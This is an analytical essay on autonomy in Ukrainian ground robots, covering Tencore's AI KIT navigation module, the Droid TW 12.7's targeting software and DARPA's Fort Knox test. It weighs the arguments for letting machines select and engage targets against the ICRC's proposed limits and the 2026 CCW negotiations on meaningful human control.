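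According to LB.ua's *Tencore інтегрує модулі AI KIT у базову комплектацію всіх нових НРК TerMIT* (2026), the module helps the operator keep the robot on a set route and analyses the surroundings. Off the road, it looks for a way through or for ruts left by other vehicles, as Tencore explained in Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026). It then judges whether the robot can cross the ground ahead without getting stuck, tipping or breaking (traversability). The module assesses the size and nature of an obstacle, such as a fallen tree or a wrecked vehicle, without needing to identify it. A rule written in advance determines whether the robot goes on, and what it does if it can't. A thermal camera finds obstacles at night and in bad weather, and Tencore has since added support for ordinary daytime cameras.

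Tencore's developers first taught the software to tell ruts in snow from open ground, and in spring they moved on to forest roads, tree belts and broken-up tracks, the company's chief executive, Maksym Vasylchenko, said, according to LB.ua. They are still working on recognising objects and estimating the risk of mines. That gap is serious because the system looks for ruts, which show where a vehicle once got through but also show the enemy where the next one is likely to go.

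AI KIT is mainly meant to continue a mission after the robot loses both its link to the operator and its satellite positioning. The module detects the loss of link and carries on under pre-programmed rules. It is unclear how well this works. Tencore told Militarnyi that it was still working on movement without operator input, communications or GPS, and that most of the missions customers had asked for needed this ability. Most likely, AI KIT can already get a robot through some gaps in the link, but not through a long stretch with no link and no satellite positioning.

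### The Achilles mission and the 17 hours

The Achilles brigade used Termits with AI KIT on a combat mission in late August 2026. Tencore gave one figure for the mission, 17 hours, which in the original Ukrainian, quoted by UNIAN, describes the length of the route ("a route of 17 hours"). The headline of Katola (2026), *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*, could easily be read as meaning 17 hours of self-driving. Novynarnia reports that the route was planned for 17 hours, while Militarnyi's English version reports that it took 17 hours to complete. None of these accounts gives the distance, the number of interventions or the share that the software drove.

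At 6 km/h, the robots would have covered about 100 kilometres in 17 hours of driving, but the maker of the Varkhan claims a range of only 37 kilometres. Termits may go further on a charge, but probably not three times as far. The robots presumably spent much of the mission waiting, which fits Tencore's remark that AI KIT also works while the robot stands still and uses little power.

The Achilles operator said the software helped the robots cross stretches with difficult terrain and an unstable link, which suggests it played a modest role. His description is consistent with a person driving most of the route and AI KIT filling in where remote operation was failing. That would still be useful, and might even be the best use of the module, but it would not be the "AI-controlled" operation that Tencore announced on 2 December. Two days later the company called AI KIT an intelligent system for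 assisting the operator, which seems more accurate.

Khartiia's press service called Lava's run the first of its kind in combat, and Tencore called its own mission the first military operation in the world with ground platforms under AI control. No outside observer has confirmed either account. Katola notes that in an interview published on 11 November, Tencore had said only "maybe" and had not named the unit. Tencore says it held back details for security reasons. Its mission came first if Lava's run took place after August, but Lava's announcement does not give a date. Lava has reported how much of the route its software drove, and Tencore has not. That gap matters more than which mission came first, because without Tencore's figure nobody can say whether the two achievements are comparable.

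Tencore has delivered more than 20 modules to military units and is preparing another 210. In December it made AI KIT standard on every new Termit 2.0. The roughly 230 modules would equip about one in a hundred of the ground robots that the ministry had contracted by August, so remote operation will remain the norm for some time. Tencore's announcement includes no price, so RAND's objection about cost remains unanswered.

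American soldiers have tried a similar division of work in training. Overland AI (2025), a company in Seattle, reports that army engineers and paratroopers ran 15 missions with two of its self-driving vehicles at Fort Leonard Wood in Missouri. The soldiers set the routes and tasks on a screen, and some changed the tasks midway in response to enemy activity. Planning two simultaneous missions, with more than 20 checkpoints and five tasks per vehicle, took under three minutes. Some missions involved breaching obstacles or placing munitions, so soldiers were making decisions about force while the vehicles drove. These are the manufacturer's claims about training missions, and it does not report how often anyone had to take over.

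### Judgements that move with the steering

Whoever steers a robot also decides when to stop, how long to wait and whether to leave the road. A bad choice may lead to a lost robot and a late delivery of water and ammunition, or to the death of a wounded soldier being evacuated. The Lava regiment expects to take on evacuation next, so software could be making these decisions fairly soon.

Suppose a tree has fallen across the route of a robot carrying a casualty. The robot can wait and risk being seen by a drone, go round over ground that nobody has checked for mines, or turn back, which may add an hour to the journey of someone wearing a tourniquet. Before choosing, an operator can ask a medic how long the casualty has and check the sky through another drone's camera. AI KIT follows a rule that somebody wrote before the robot set out. A person has still made the decision, but for obstacles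 in general and without knowing who the robot would be carrying.

Supporters of self-driving can reasonably reply that the operator can overrule the software while the link holds, and that once he loses the video he can't judge anything. A crude rule is then better than leaving a wounded man on a robot stopped in the open. Crews might also choose the rule for each trip, so that a robot carrying crates waits for the link to return and one carrying a casualty keeps going. Tencore does not describe such a setting, though it doesn't sound hard to add.

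The reply is weaker when the obstacle is a person lying on the ground. Tencore's examples of obstacles are trees and vehicles, and a wounded soldier lying in a rut is roughly the size of a log. Software that checks only whether an obstacle blocks the path might steer round him, which is better than hitting him, but an operator would recognise that he needed help. Tencore wants future versions to identify unknown objects and report them to the operator, which seems close to essential for a robot on an evacuation route.

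The wounded should have a say too. Some already refuse to ride on a robot even when a person is driving it. They would need to know whether anyone will be driving when the video feed fails, but a soldier who has lost a lot of blood is in no condition to consider that, so a unit would do better to explain it to everyone beforehand.

Units' requests suggest how much autonomy they want for now. The Termit can already unload its cargo automatically at the end of a route, but Tencore told Militarnyi that nobody had asked for it to do so while out of contact. Soldiers may not need the feature, or they may want someone to check that the right people are waiting before a robot drops a load of ammunition.

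Armed robots make it hardest to separate driving from decisions about force, and Lava plans to extend its system to combat tasks. If software parks a robot with a machine gun, a person can still do the firing, but where the robot parks determines what the gun can reach and what the operator can see. For a robot carrying explosives, driving to the target is most of the attack. In Objectiv's *Щоб не сталося те, що в "Дюні" та "Термінаторі"* (2026), Mykola Volokhov, who commands the TERRA drone group in the 3rd Army Corps, said that flying drones deal with this by having the operator find and identify the target, with software taking over when the drone drops too low to keep its link.

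Volokhov considers that a human decision, and this is reasonable for a drone in the last seconds of its flight. Ground robots are much slower. At 6 km/h, one that loses its link 500 metres from a dugout needs five minutes to get there. In that time the men inside could come out and surrender, as the Russians with the cardboard sign did in 2025, and the person who chose the target could not call the robot back.

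## The case for letting the machine select and engage targets

An armed robot that needs its operator's approval to fire cannot do so while jamming blocks the link, so an assault group can walk past it even if its cameras are working and its gun is loaded. This is the most practical reason for letting software select and attack targets by itself. Danylo Tsvok, the head of the Ukrainian defence ministry's artificial intelligence centre, accepts part of this argument. UNIAN reports that he regards artificial intelligence as a matter of survival against a larger and better-equipped enemy, and considers it crucial that equipment keeps working under heavy jamming. He wants to automate "part of the chain of engagement" but does not specify which part.

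Extra communication links would solve some of the problem. The Droid TW 12.7, the machine-gun robot behind the 45-day claim, works by ordinary radio up to five kilometres from its control station, according to *Droid TW-12.7*, a data sheet from the Ukrainian state arms exporter Spetstechnoexport. Buyers can add a mesh network, a mobile-phone connection or a satellite link. A crew with three channels would need autonomous fire only if all three failed at once.

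Some threats also arrive faster than a person can react. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology whose research the US Army helped to fund, argues in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* that battle already moves too fast for soldiers to make sound decisions. An FPV drone flying at 100 km/h covers 300 metres in about 11 seconds. In that time an operator has to notice the alert, check the picture, aim and fire, over a link that adds delay. Attackers on motorcycles at 50 km/h would take about 22 seconds to cover the same distance, and a soldier running at 10 km/h nearly two minutes. Arkin's argument is therefore strong for drones but fairly weak for infantry, the targets an operator most needs time to identify.

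Ukraine is also short of soldiers, and an armed robot that guards a position day and night needs between three and four operators if each works 200 hours a month. In Defense One's *Russians will surrender to robots. Russian robots won't*, Max Maslii, a Ukrainian air force captain, hopes that operators will eventually stop piloting drones one at a time. They would instead put drones in the right place, look after the systems that manage them and turn them on.

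If software watches the video from robots on guard and calls the operator when something moves, one person can cover several guns on a quiet night. This achieves most of the saving in operators without letting the software fire. But one operator can't handle every gun when several positions come under attack at once. The commander would then have to either leave some guns idle until the operator is free or let them fire unsupervised.

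The remaining practical argument is that Russia may automate first. If Russian robots fired as soon as they detected something, a Ukrainian robot that waited for an operator's approval would lose most duels with them.

### What Russia has automated

Russian practice supports that fear more in the air than on the ground. Defense One reported in the spring of 2026 that Russia's robotic operations consisted of strikes with one-way attack drones and, occasionally, evacuation of the wounded. Russian robots were not taking positions. Ukraine later claimed to have hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots, which suggests that Russia uses more of them than Defense One's account implies, but the use of robots to carry ammunition is not evidence that Russia has automated firing.

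Russia's official position is also that people decide on the use of force, if the assurance its defence ministry official gave in 2023 still stands. Its flying weapons give reason to doubt this. The Lancet, an attack drone made by the Russian company ZALA, navigates its final approach by matching its camera image to preloaded maps. Defense One considers this good enough for Russia because Russian forces care less about hitting the right target or harming bystanders. That is an American outlet's judgement of Russian attitudes, but it fits what Ukrainian specialists believe about the Molniya drone at the petrol station.

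If the judgement is right, Ukraine may well face crude autonomous weapons before it has reliable ones of its own, because an army that tolerates mistakes can use immature software sooner. But Ukraine would gain little by copying these weapons. The mistakes would happen on Ukrainian soil, often near Ukrainian civilians. A gun that fires quickly at people also does nothing to stop an autonomous Russian drone such as a Lancet, so the better response is a weapon that can shoot the drone down.

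### Arkin's robots without fear or anger

Arkin also makes a humanitarian argument, which would apply even to an army with plenty of soldiers and perfect radios. He thinks robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) begins with the effect of fear on soldiers. A soldier who can't tell whether the figure in a doorway is armed may shoot first, because waiting could get him killed. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can wait, and its commander can accept losing it.

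Anger is the next problem, for which Arkin relies on a survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq that the US Army Surgeon General's office published in 2006. About 10 percent reported mistreating civilians by hitting or kicking them or damaging their property unnecessarily. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to do so. Seventeen percent agreed that troops should treat all civilians as insurgents. Forty-five percent of soldiers and 60 percent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person.

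People under stress also tend to fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin thinks this contributed to the American warship USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He argues that a robot need not have this weakness, and that it could combine information from more sensors than a person can, and much faster. Robots working alongside soldiers could also record and report violations, which might deter some.

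Arkin compares a robot with a soldier on the spot. In Ukraine the alternative is often a remotely operated robot, whose operator can also risk waiting. A camera also records a violation whether a person or the machine fires. Remote operation therefore already provides two of Arkin's benefits. It doesn't remove anger or fixed expectations, and Arkin points to press reports that blamed the crews of American drones for civilian deaths. Like Schwarz, he worries that distance makes killing feel unreal, though she would probably reject his solution.

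The survey supports this case less than it appears to. Much of the misconduct it records is unarmed violence or damage to property, and soldiers searching houses could still do both with a robot standing guard outside. The findings Arkin lists don't include a rate of unlawful shootings, the figure an armed robot would have to improve on.

A robot without fear or anger would also lack any reluctance to kill. Arkin cites an American study from the Second World War in which only 15 percent of the 400 men interviewed had fired at the enemy during an engagement. Historians have disputed the figure. If it is even partly right, many soldiers hold back when they could shoot, and some of the people they spare are presumably civilians or men trying to surrender.

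Arkin himself expects robots to outperform soldiers, but "not soon and not easily", and his laboratory had tested its prototype only in simulation. He lists several unsolved problems, including telling fighters from civilians, recognising people who are hors de combat and making clear who is responsible for what the robot does. In 2013 he supported a moratorium until the technology could meet international standards. In a later article, he restricts the robots to specialised missions such as clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding a perimeter in a demilitarised zone, where almost anyone who appears is likely to be a soldier.

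Parts of the Ukrainian kill zone resemble that last case because most civilians have left, but some remain, and wounded or surrendering soldiers can appear anywhere along the front. Arkin argues that if a robot can do better than soldiers, armies may have a moral duty to use it. That argument depends on whether any robot can tell these people from legitimate targets.

### From detection to firing on the Droid TW 12.7

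Software on the Droid TW 12.7 can already do much of the work of an attack, starting with detection, which it shares with the operator. The robot has a daytime camera that picks up people at up to 1,000 metres, a wide-angle camera for the ground ahead and a thermal camera that works to 600 or 700 metres depending on the weather. These ranges come from DevDroid's chief executive, Yurii Poritskyi, in Militarnyi's *Ukrainian DevDroid Deploys AI-Driven Target Detection for UGV Platforms*. The defence ministry gives longer ranges for the Droid TW family, 1.5 kilometres by day and one kilometre at night, perhaps for different cameras or larger targets such as vehicles.

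According to NextGen Defense, the detection software has two modes, and the operator switches between them. One alerts the operator to any change in the picture. This should catch a soldier whom the software would not recognise as a person, but a dog or a swaying branch could also set it off, and a man lying still would not. The other mode responds only to people, which should produce fewer false alarms but risks missing someone under camouflage. Both modes end with an alert for the operator to check.

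The next step is identification, and the operator does most of it. NextGen Defense reports DevDroid's claim that training on real combat footage helps the robot distinguish hostile soldiers from other objects. Poritskyi claims less, describing only a mode that detects people.

Software can also take over tracking and aiming. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Droid TW* mentions additional equipment for "autonomous target acquisition" and a module that calculates the bullet's path. The operator can also aim by hand, with a tablet or a gamepad. The exporter's data sheet lists both "manual and AI-assisted automatic targeting".

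BGR's *Ukrainian Troops Are Getting Tons Of War Robots* describes a remote-controlled machine with recognition and tracking software. The operator fires the gun, and neither the ministry nor the exporter claims that the machine can shoot by itself. However, "targeting" is vague, because it could mean aiming the gun or choosing whom to aim it at.

It is also unclear whether an older DevDroid turret needed the operator's approval to fire. According to StrategyPage's *Weapons* (2024), its software signalled the operator when it detected someone and made its calculations before opening fire, and the operator could "cancel a decision to open fire". Taken literally, this means the operator was on the loop, and the gun would fire unless he was awake, attentive and connected enough to stop it. StrategyPage is a minor source and may have worded this loosely, but anyone inspecting such a turret should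 check whether it waits for approval.

Ceasing fire is also up to the operator. No public description of the Droid mentions software that recognises a surrender.

The operator of a Droid with all this equipment therefore has two main jobs, identifying the person in the picture and deciding whether to shoot. Removing the operator would probably take little new hardware, because the software already detects people and can aim the gun. A unit under heavy jamming might be tempted to do it. The main obstacles are DevDroid's design and the unit's orders.

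### DARPA's test at Fort Knox

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has tried a similar arrangement with robots that search as a group. On 15 October 2026, four driverless vehicles looked for mock enemy targets on a range at Fort Knox, Kentucky. Campbell and Slayton (2026), in *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets*, report that US European Command requested the test to see whether such vehicles could locate enemy forces ahead of American troops. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* attributes the request to European allies, but European Command is an American headquarters.

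The vehicles ran software from RACER, a DARPA programme for off-road driving. DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) shows that army engineers had already used a heavier RACER vehicle in a breaching demonstration in October 2025. The Fort Knox test added the search for targets.

The fullest account is OKDIARIO's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox*, which draws on an article by the US Army. The exercise began with a simulated warning from satellite images. An operator assigned the mission, which requires only marking a grid over passable ground, and the vehicles used their own sensors to cross it. One drove up a hill while the other three waited. Halfway up, it detected a possible target and stopped for orders. Two others moved up to cover it, and a simulated rocket struck a target about 275 metres away. The fourth moved forward as the first reached the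 top. Three of the vehicles carried a drone that could fly closer to look, or attack if fitted with a munition.

In the test, the robots handled movement, detection and tracking autonomously, according to Jason Gregory of DARPA. The operator received each detection as an image cropped from the robot's view and decided how to respond. Gregory said the robots do not pull the trigger until a human tells them to.

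About two dozen military and government visitors watched what the army called the first complete test of the system, from satellite image to the ground. OKDIARIO notes that no figures have been published for hits, misses or response times, so nobody outside the project can tell how many targets the vehicles drove past or how often they stopped for a rock. The rocket was simulated, so the test didn't measure accuracy either. DARPA planned another test for December to get soldiers' opinions.

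Supporters of autonomous engagement could still cite the test, because the lead vehicle stood on a hillside waiting for a person to look at a picture. OKDIARIO's account mentions no jamming, but in the kill zone, a vehicle that lost its link at that moment would stay there until a drone found it. An opponent could reply that the cropped picture might show a man with a rifle and leave out the children beside him, so the operator needs more time and a wider view. The onboard drones could provide that view, but only while the link lasts.

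### Why shooting at drones is different

Letting a machine fire on its own is easiest to accept when the target is a drone. The idea is older than the present war. Arkin's examples include the Patriot missile system and Phalanx, a gun on American warships that the US Navy says can search for, track and engage a target autonomously.

An FPV drone is a different kind of target from a person. It has nobody aboard, so a mistaken shot usually destroys only equipment. It cannot surrender or be wounded, so if it is a lawful target when the gun begins to turn, it is still one when the gun fires. It is also easier to recognise, because few other things of that size fly straight at a trench at 100 km/h, whereas a soldier and a farmer may look alike at 600 metres. Finally, a drone will often kill a crew that waits to be certain before firing.

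Captain Yabchanka's wish for a mobile anti-FPV weapon is easy to understand. According to a Ukrainian military representative in *DDAC 2026* (Rozouvan, 2026), flying drones carry out more than 70 percent of Ukraine's successful assault missions, and ground robots carry out a very small portion. If Russian attacks follow a similar pattern, a mobile gun that could stop drones would protect more soldiers than one that shot at infantry. Hitting a drone from a moving vehicle is hard, but the U.S. Army claims to have managed it. *Army Armaments Center develops new counter-UAS capability* (U.S. Army) describes aiming software, first developed for a helicopter programme, that lets a remotely operated gun hit small moving targets while its vehicle is moving.

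Even so, the US Army has been slow to remove the person. In August 2026 its engineers tested mine-clearing equipment at Fort Bragg in North Carolina, with a turret to protect them from drones. Biesecker, in *Interview with Col. Burges and Col. Monaghan*, calls the turret an autonomous shotgun system. Military Times' *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026), describing what appears to be the same turret, reports that a human had to authorise it to fire. "Autonomous" evidently meant that the turret could find and follow a drone by itself.

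There are sensible reasons for that caution. Many friendly drones fly in the same sky, and a crew that shoots down its own reconnaissance drone may lose sight of an attack. Falling shots can also hit people on the ground. Shotgun pellets lose their force within a few hundred metres, but a heavy machine-gun bullet can kill someone well over a kilometre away. An automatic turret therefore needs limits on where it may point, and these matter more in a village than in an empty field. With those limits in place, the case for letting it fire by itself is good.

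The case for letting a machine engage drones doesn't extend to people, even though a camera and motor that can follow a drone can also follow a person, who is slower and easier to hit. None of the reasons a drone is an acceptable target, including that it has no one aboard and cannot surrender, applies to a person.

### Whether a machine can weigh a life

The main moral objection would remain even if the software never mistook a civilian for a soldier. Deciding to kill someone requires weighing that person's life, which a machine cannot do because it does not understand what anyone loses by dying. Soldiers sometimes spare an enemy they could lawfully shoot, such as one who is washing or smoking a cigarette, but software set to fire at enemy soldiers would shoot him every time.

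Robert Sparrow's *Robots and respect* (2016) gives the objection a philosophical basis. Sparrow argues that the principle of distinction, which requires attackers to separate fighters from civilians, reflects both a wish to limit deaths and a respect that people owe even to their enemies. He thinks an autonomous weapon violates that respect. But he concedes that the ethical case for autonomous targeting, at least in restricted domains, is stronger than other critics have admitted.

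One reply is that a person still decides, but earlier, by choosing the place and switching the weapon on. Arkin insists that a human must always bear responsibility for the weapon's use. He compares autonomous robots with weapons that armies already have, such as anti-tank mines and missiles that need no guidance after launch. Armies also shell trenches without anyone weighing each life there.

The comparison works for a missile fired at a target somebody has just seen, but much less well for a robot left to guard a road for a week, because the person who switched it on knew nothing about whoever would come along on the fifth day. That robot is closer to a mine. Most countries have banned mines designed to go off when a person steps on them, largely because they go off no matter who that person is, so the precedent does little to help supporters' case.

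Arkin's better reply is that results matter more than how the decision is made. Soldiers in fear of their lives often do not deliberate at all, and a family sheltering in a cellar cares more about surviving than about how the attacker made the decision. If robots killed fewer civilians, refusing to use them would mean accepting extra deaths so that a human could make the decision. He compares this argument to Human Rights Watch's position that armies have a moral duty to use precision-guided munitions in cities.

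Nobody has shown that robots do kill fewer civilians, though this argument would be hard to answer if someone had. The fair comparison is with a remotely operated robot, whose operator isn't afraid for his life either. For now, then, respecting the objection probably does civilians little harm, but it does leave soldiers in a trench without their machine gun whenever the link fails.

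## The case for legal limits that keep people in control of force

Ukraine mostly leaves the decision to fire on people to operators, but no treaty requires this, and a commander who keeps losing positions because of jamming has good reason to want the policy changed. Campaigners, the Red Cross and many governments want international law to settle in advance who makes that decision in every army. They must first define control, which is harder than it sounds, and then write rules that soldiers can follow and courts can apply.

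### What counts as control

Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons law, popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, when it asked the British government to commit to such control over individual attacks. The word "individual" matters because a minister can approve a model of robot, or a general can launch an offensive, without controlling any particular attack. In an early memorandum for diplomats, Article 36 explained that the people behind an attack need enough information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's effects, that one of them has to take a positive step to begin the attack, and that they have to be accountable for the result. An operator who can only cancel a shot that software has already selected takes no such step.

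The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven turned the phrase into a theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They argue that pressing a button is little proof of control, since someone may press it with no idea of what will follow. Their theory borrows from work on free will, according to which a person controls an action if the process that produces it responds to reasons and is the person's own. They derive two conditions from this account.

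The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so that it holds fire when there is good reason to. The second, tracing, requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one person who understood what the system could do and knew that others could rightly hold him responsible. The system here includes the crew and the radio link as well as the robot. Neither condition requires a person to fire the weapon, so good enough software could in principle meet them, and a badly prepared operator could fail to.

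The 3rd Assault Brigade says a robot with a heavy machine gun held a post for 45 days. At a post like that, an operator with a clear picture can respond to reasons for firing, such as an attack on the trench behind, and to reasons against, such as a man raising his hands. If the crew lets the software fire whenever it detects a person, the gun responds to a human shape. Nobody would give that as a reason for the shot, so the gun fails the tracking condition. The commander can reduce the problem by covering only ground that no civilian uses, but a soldier can surrender anywhere.

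Tracing is easier at a fixed post. Somebody chose the spot, the arc of fire and the software's settings, and probably knows which houses nearby still have people in them. That knowledge goes out of date over several weeks. The officer who set up the gun may move to another sector, or a villager may come back for her belongings. Tracing can also fail under remote operation. An operator with a few days of training, as Mykola of the 33rd Mechanized Brigade had for his supply robot, might not recognize a wounded man through a thermal camera.

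An explosive robot sent towards a dugout without a control link gives almost the opposite result. Tracing is simple because a commander picked the dugout and knew that he couldn't call the robot back. Tracking fails if the men inside come out to surrender, because the robot can't respond. If the robot carries a gun and searches for soldiers by itself, tracing becomes doubtful too. Investigators could find the officer who sent it, but he could truthfully say that he had never decided to shoot the person who died.

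Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory of control would be hard to use in court. It counts a robot as under human control only if the robot responds to relevant moral reasons. Responding to a commander's reasons is not enough, because a robot that killed everyone in a village on his orders would do that perfectly. A judge would therefore have to decide which moral reasons are relevant before deciding whether anyone was in control. Limits on where, when and at what a weapon may fire are much easier to check.

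### What the Red Cross would prohibit

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps to develop the laws of war, has proposed legal limits to keep people in control of force. Its reasoning starts with how an autonomous weapon selects targets. According to its *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law*, the weapon compares what its sensors pick up with a general "target profile", so the user does not choose or even know the specific target.

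The ICRC (2026) would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and restrict the rest. It considers a weapon unpredictable if the user cannot anticipate and limit its effects. A ground robot built with ordinary technology could meet that definition. Software that learned to recognise soldiers against snow may behave differently in summer undergrowth, and a unit that has tested it only in winter can't predict how. The ICRC therefore also wants weapons tested in realistic and varied conditions.

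The second prohibition would affect armed ground robots most. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contains a draft clause against weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The Droid TW 12.7 could still alert its operator when it detected a person, because an alert is not an attack, but it could not fire automatically in response. A crew could park an explosive robot beside a path and detonate it by radio, but could not leave it to explode when someone walked past.

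The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons that target people would not seriously endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also expects these weapons to spread to police forces and armed groups. Police may use lethal force only as a last resort, and a machine that fires at human shapes cannot judge when that applies. These are predictions, since armies have hardly used such weapons yet, but the worry about spread is reasonable for a robot that costs about as much as a car.

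### What it would restrict

For the remaining weapons, the ICRC wants to allow only targets that are military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, missiles and military radars. A civilian bus that carries troops becomes a military objective by use, but it may no longer be one by the time the weapon strikes. Under this limit, a robot could attack a tank without asking its operator, even with people inside. It could not do the same to a farmhouse that soldiers had occupied, or to a civilian motorcycle that one of them was riding.

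The rule is harder to apply to drones. An FPV drone built to carry a warhead is presumably military by nature. A camera drone bought in a shop to direct artillery is military only by use, and a turret's sensors may not be able to tell the two apart. Read literally, the rule could stop a turret from firing automatically at some of the drones that guide attacks on its own crew. The drafters would probably want to clarify this, since automatic guns are easiest to justify when their targets are drones.

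The ICRC (2022) also proposed limits on duration, area and scale, so that people can exercise judgement over a specific attack. A limit on duration would help most at a fixed post. The Droid reportedly needs recharging every two days, which gives its crew a chance to check whether anything has changed, but civilians can walk into view well before then. A limit of an hour or two would be more useful, but it would make more work for a crew trying to save labour.

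A limit on area is simple for a parked robot, because a mechanical stop can keep the gun from swinging towards a village. A moving robot needs an accurate position to stay within such a limit, and jamming often knocks out satellite positioning. It would need another way to find its position, or a rule against firing when its position was uncertain. A limit on scale could be a maximum number of rounds or engagements before a person has to approve more.

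The ICRC's position also calls for effective supervision, with a person able to step in and switch the weapon off in time. This conflicts with the main military reason for autonomous fire, which is to keep a gun working when jamming has cut the link, because the operator then can't switch it off remotely. An army could let the gun fire only while the link holds, but autonomy would then remove only the delay of the operator's reaction, and jamming would still stop the gun. Even with a good link, an FPV drone leaves a supervisor only seconds to react, so supervising an anti-drone turret mostly means deciding when to switch it on.

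### What governments have agreed

None of these proposals is binding law. States have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

A group of experts from these governments finished three years of work on 4 September 2026 by adopting a set of non-binding "elements" for a possible instrument. The elements include a description of autonomous weapons, some prohibitions, a requirement for human judgement and control, and measures on accountability, as the group's chair explained in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting.

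The description may cover more robots than their makers expect. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft, described systems that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair stated for the record in September that a system's capability is what matters, whatever its purpose. A turret with an automatic firing mode would therefore count even if its crew always kept that mode off. The rules would apply to the turret, but this would not in itself make it illegal. To stay outside the description, a maker would have to build a gun that cannot fire without a signal from the operator.

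The chair also distinguished a class of targets from a specific group chosen by the attack's planners, such as a particular formation. A robot told to attack any soldier on a road is choosing within a class, so the description covers it. The description may not cover a robot sent after a platoon that its crew has identified. Excluding it seems sensible for an attack lasting ten minutes, but a robot could hunt the same platoon for days, and by then some of the soldiers may be wounded or trying to surrender.

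At the same meeting, Türkiye said it understood the text to allow autonomous navigation and self-protection within limits a person had approved beforehand. This reading would allow self-driving supply robots. Self-protection is more worrying on an armed robot, because it could include shooting anyone who comes close enough to capture the machine. Ronald Arkin's humanitarian case for armed robots depends on their not needing to protect themselves. Türkiye's reading does not bind other governments, but it would be much worse to discover the disagreement after a shooting than before one.

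The chair had to cut a good deal of text to get everyone's agreement. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from the final week, he explains why he dropped one paragraph. Some governments rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. Austria regretted the loss and later complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. The ICRC's two most important proposals, a ban on targeting people and a rule limiting targets to objectives that are military by nature, were already missing from the summer draft.

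The UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, gave the proposals more support. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in its First Committee calling for negotiations, according to the ICRC statement in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Such resolutions aren't binding, and governments give up little by voting for them. The previous year's General Assembly resolution repeated that armies must not use weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war, but also recognised that new technologies could help to protect civilians in some circumstances. Before the CCW conference, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted 66 CCW parties, barely half the membership, that had said they were ready to negotiate from the experts' text.

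The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended early on 21 November. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (Alabama Public Radio, 2026) reports that Brazil and six other countries proposed treaty negotiations but failed to get them. The parties instead agreed that the expert group should spend two more years drafting an instrument and then recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. She also acknowledged that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026. In August, he and the ICRC's president had warned in a joint appeal that the world was "dangerously close" to letting machines target humans (Al-Monitor, 2026).

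Nakamitsu is right that this is progress, since the experts' previous task was only to list possible elements. But it will change nothing at the front before 2028, and even then a CCW protocol binds only the states that accept it.

### Russia, the United States and Ukraine

Russia opposes new rules. Its delegate told the preparatory meeting in September that existing law fully covers weapons using artificial intelligence, that he saw no convincing argument for further restrictions, and that such weapons could reduce harm. He called human control important but wanted each state to decide what form it takes. A rule would do little to constrain armies if each could define its own compliance. LB.ua, citing the Guardian's account of the November conference, reported that Russia was dragging out the negotiations to prevent tougher limits.

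The United States also opposed binding rules, but its delegates were more enthusiastic about the experts' work. They praised its passages on control and human judgement, and asked for more time to explain how existing law applies. American policy rests on Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The right level depends on the weapon and the situation, so the directive doesn't require a person to approve every target. The robots at Fort Knox met a stricter standard, because they waited for a human before attacking.

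Under the directive, most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Some supervised weapons that defend against objects such as missiles are exempt. The directive is more detailed than anything Russia has offered, but it is a department's internal policy, which a defence secretary can rewrite without asking Congress or any other country.

The same Guardian account lists Ukraine among the states that supported a protocol or would have accepted one, but does not specify which position Ukraine took. If the enemy came on foot, the ICRC's version would forbid Ukraine from using the self-operating turret that Danylo Tsvok of the defence ministry suggested in June.

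### Whether existing law is enough

Russia's argument that existing law is enough is reasonable, whatever its motives. The laws of war already forbid attacks on civilians and on people who are hors de combat, whatever weapon an army uses. Leaving a gun to fire at anyone who moves in an inhabited village is already unlawful. Many states must also review each new weapon before they use it, under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, after which the campaign group Article 36 is named.

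But the general rules give soldiers little guidance. They do not specify whether a sergeant may switch a turret to automatic at dusk, or for how long, in an area that the last civilian left in March. Austria warned at the preparatory meeting that without more specific rules, each government would make its own interpretation. Ukraine's could differ from Poland's even when their soldiers use the same robot.

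The ICRC's objection that an autonomous weapon can't recognise a surrender also applies to artillery shells, and nobody proposes to ban shells that land on trenches. An autonomous gun, though, may wait for days after anyone last looked at its target area. That is a good reason to limit how long it may operate, but it does not obviously justify banning a gun that covers a single path for ten minutes during an assault. To oppose that use, the ICRC has to rely on its other reasons, that the weapons will spread and that machines should not target people at all. The second is a moral conviction, and someone who does not share it may reasonably prefer strict limits on time and place.

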